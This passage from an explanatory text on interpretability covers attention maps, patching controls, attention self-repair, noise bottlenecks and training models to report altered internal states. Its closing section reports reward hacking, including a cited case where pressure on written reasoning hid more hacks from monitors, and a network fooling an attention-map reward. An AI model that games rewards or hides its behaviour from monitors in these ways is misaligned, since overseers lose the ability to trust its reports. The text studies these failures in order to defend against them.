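Controls help to separate such disruption from a real effect. For example, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) also patches the same number of randomly chosen heads, and counts an effect only if the heads being tested do better than the random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating an analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, because many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. If the attention maps of an untrained copy scored as well as those of the trained network, the score would reflect the pictures or the architecture rather than what the network had learned.

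Comparing internal vectors can also show where information gets lost. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe picture safe, it correctly answered a separate question about the hazard. In most of these cases, the hazard shifted the vectors of the text after the picture only 9% to 20% as far as it did when the model judged correctly. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues then strengthened this text's attention to the image tokens that would push it most towards "unsafe". This corrected 32 of 59 such misses, while the alternatives they tried, including boosting random tokens, corrected at most 18. Attention weights can therefore affect a decision, but a heatmap drawn from the final token doesn't show these weights.

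### When the softmax hides a cut

Redundant content can keep an intervention from changing the output, even inside a single attention head. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair. In its example, a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens with values of 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If a tester removes the score of either the first or the second token, the softmax moves that token's weight to the other, and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only when the tester removes both scores.

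Gradients miss this as well. If $s_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $g_j$ is how strongly the answer depends on that weight, the gradient for the token's attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k\Big)$$

where $z$ is the score of the answer. In the example, $g_j$ is 1 for both attended tokens and so is the weighted average, which makes both gradients zero.

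Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in seven language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They picked cases in which several tokens contributed substantially to a head's output, and removed the two largest attention scores separately and together. Removing both generally had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects. They measured these effects locally so that later layers could not compensate. The result therefore shows that self-repair is common in such cases, but not how often it hides the cause of a final answer.

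The GIM method leaves the model's answer unchanged but calculates the gradients with a flatter softmax. Suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. GIM flattens them to about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. Putting these into the formula raises the gradient for each of the first two tokens from 0.005 to 0.031, because the third token now pulls the average down more. GIM also corrects for a later step that rescales the vectors, and for places where the network multiplies two quantities.

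To evaluate GIM, Edin and colleagues removed the words it ranked highest and measured how far the model's output fell, as a share of the original. On a fact-checking dataset, the average fall in Llama-3.2 1B was 0.62 with GIM, 0.39 with simple gradients and 0.60 with AttnLRP, the strongest earlier method. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, GIM did worse than AttnLRP, with a fall of 0.51 compared with 0.61. GIM scored best in most combinations of model and dataset, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't show the improvement comes from correcting self-repair.

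It can also be unclear which routes contributed to a decision. Two routes can both be causes even if cutting either one changes nothing, just as two soldiers' shots can both cause a prisoner's death when either alone would have killed him. But a route that starts to carry information only after a tester cuts another one played no part in the original decision. Patching helps distinguish these cases because vectors saved from an untouched run contain only what the route carried in that run.

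### Limiting and measuring the flow

Once a tester has found a covert channel, a designer can remove it, limit it or make it visible. Making it visible is sometimes as easy as showing the speed reading beside the attention map. Gaze-contingent displays limit what people can take in from the edge of their vision, and mask randomisation makes it harder for a selector to encode hidden information in its choice of patches. Inside a network, designers can limit a channel by adding noise.

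Schulz and colleagues used noise to measure how much information a trained image classifier needs from each region. They replace each feature $R$ in one layer with a mixture

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with the feature's usual mean and spread. A search then finds values of $\lambda$ that let through as little information as possible while keeping the correct class likely. For a feature one standard deviation above its mean, $\lambda = 0.9$ lets through about 3.2 bits by their measure, $\lambda = 0.5$ lets through 0.64, and $\lambda = 0$ lets through none. Adding up the features at each location gives a heatmap in bits. In a picture of monkeys, the faces supplied up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree close to zero.

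Unlike an attention weight, a score of zero bits guarantees that the network doesn't need that region to predict the class. But Schulz and colleagues note that the network may still use the region when there is no noise. If there are two red signals, for example, the search could keep one and drown out the other with noise, giving it a score of zero even though both normally affect the decision.

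Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, objects that adding a bottleneck after training tests a network under conditions it never learned to handle. He instead trained a small vision transformer with a noisy bottleneck on each of its 36 attention heads. Each head has to encode its output as a random variable $z$ before adding it to the residual stream, and the training minimises

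$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the classification error. The second is an upper bound on the information the heads pass on, summed over heads and patches, and $\beta$ sets its weight. When a head's message is pure noise, its distribution $q$ equals the standard noise $p$, so it adds nothing to the second term.

On pictures from 100 categories, accuracy ranged from 69.2% with no attention to 78.2% for an ordinary vision transformer. Passing about one nat (1.44 bits) for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, and increasing this tenfold, to about one nat per patch, added only roughly 2 more. The least restricted models came within about a point of the ordinary transformer, so the bottlenecks themselves seem to reduce accuracy slightly.

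Patches exchange information only through attention in this design, so the bottlenecks cover all of that exchange. But they don't cover the information that reaches the answer when the model averages the patches' vectors before classifying the picture. This route gave 69.2% accuracy without any attention, and an attention heatmap would omit it. The measurement also shows how much a head sends, but not what the message is about or whether later layers use it.

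### Training reports on altered states

Some developers hope that models will learn to describe their own internal states, which would make other channels visible. But a model may learn to predict the state from its input instead of reading it. Suppose a neuron usually has an activation of 2 when the text contains a number. A model trained to report the activation could learn to answer "2" whenever it finds a number. If a tester sets the neuron to 0 and the model still reports 2, the report doesn't depend on the neuron.

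*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training often produces this problem, which the researchers call causal bypass. They trained small language models to report a neuron's activation, an attention weight, or whether a learned feature was active. The reports matched the natural values well, but when the researchers replaced those values during a run, the reports often did not match the new values. For signals in late layers and away from the end of the text, they were no better than chance.

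The remedy was to make such replacements during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{altered}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}}$$

The training requires the model to report both natural and altered values correctly while keeping its ordinary predictions close to those of the original model. Testing both is important because a model that is accurate only on altered values may just be detecting that something is wrong. With this training, reports followed the altered values much better, especially in the middle layers, and were at least as accurate on natural values. The advantage on natural values was larger for unfamiliar text, such as Bengali.

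The training didn't transfer to neurons or layers that the model hadn't practised on. With a fixed amount of data, the models could learn about ten neurons or two layers. An accurate report of an attention weight also adds little for an observer who can read the weight directly, and the weight may not matter to the decision. The result is still useful because it shows that training on interventions can make a report depend on the state it describes. Doing the same for a car's stated reason for braking would be much harder, because the developers would have to find the internal cause before they could alter it.

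### Rewarding the display

Tang, Kim and colleagues could safely reward accurate reports because they had set the altered values themselves. Rewarding attention maps for looking right is much riskier. If developers reward a driving network for attending to traffic lights, an attention head can meet that target by putting 0.9 of its weight on the light while giving the light a value vector close to zero, so the light barely affects the head's output. The car's speed reading can still determine when it brakes, and the problem no longer shows in the map.

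Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In that example, training that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning made terms related to reward hacking (gaming the reward instead of doing the task) 61% rarer, while the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Developers can avoid this by leaving the attention map out of the reward, so that it remains useful as a test. If they want the agent to depend more on what it displays, they can reward it for responding correctly when they change the displayed content. They then need to reserve some kinds of intervention for the final audit, because an agent might learn to recognise the changes it was trained on, for example from the edges of a pasted patch.
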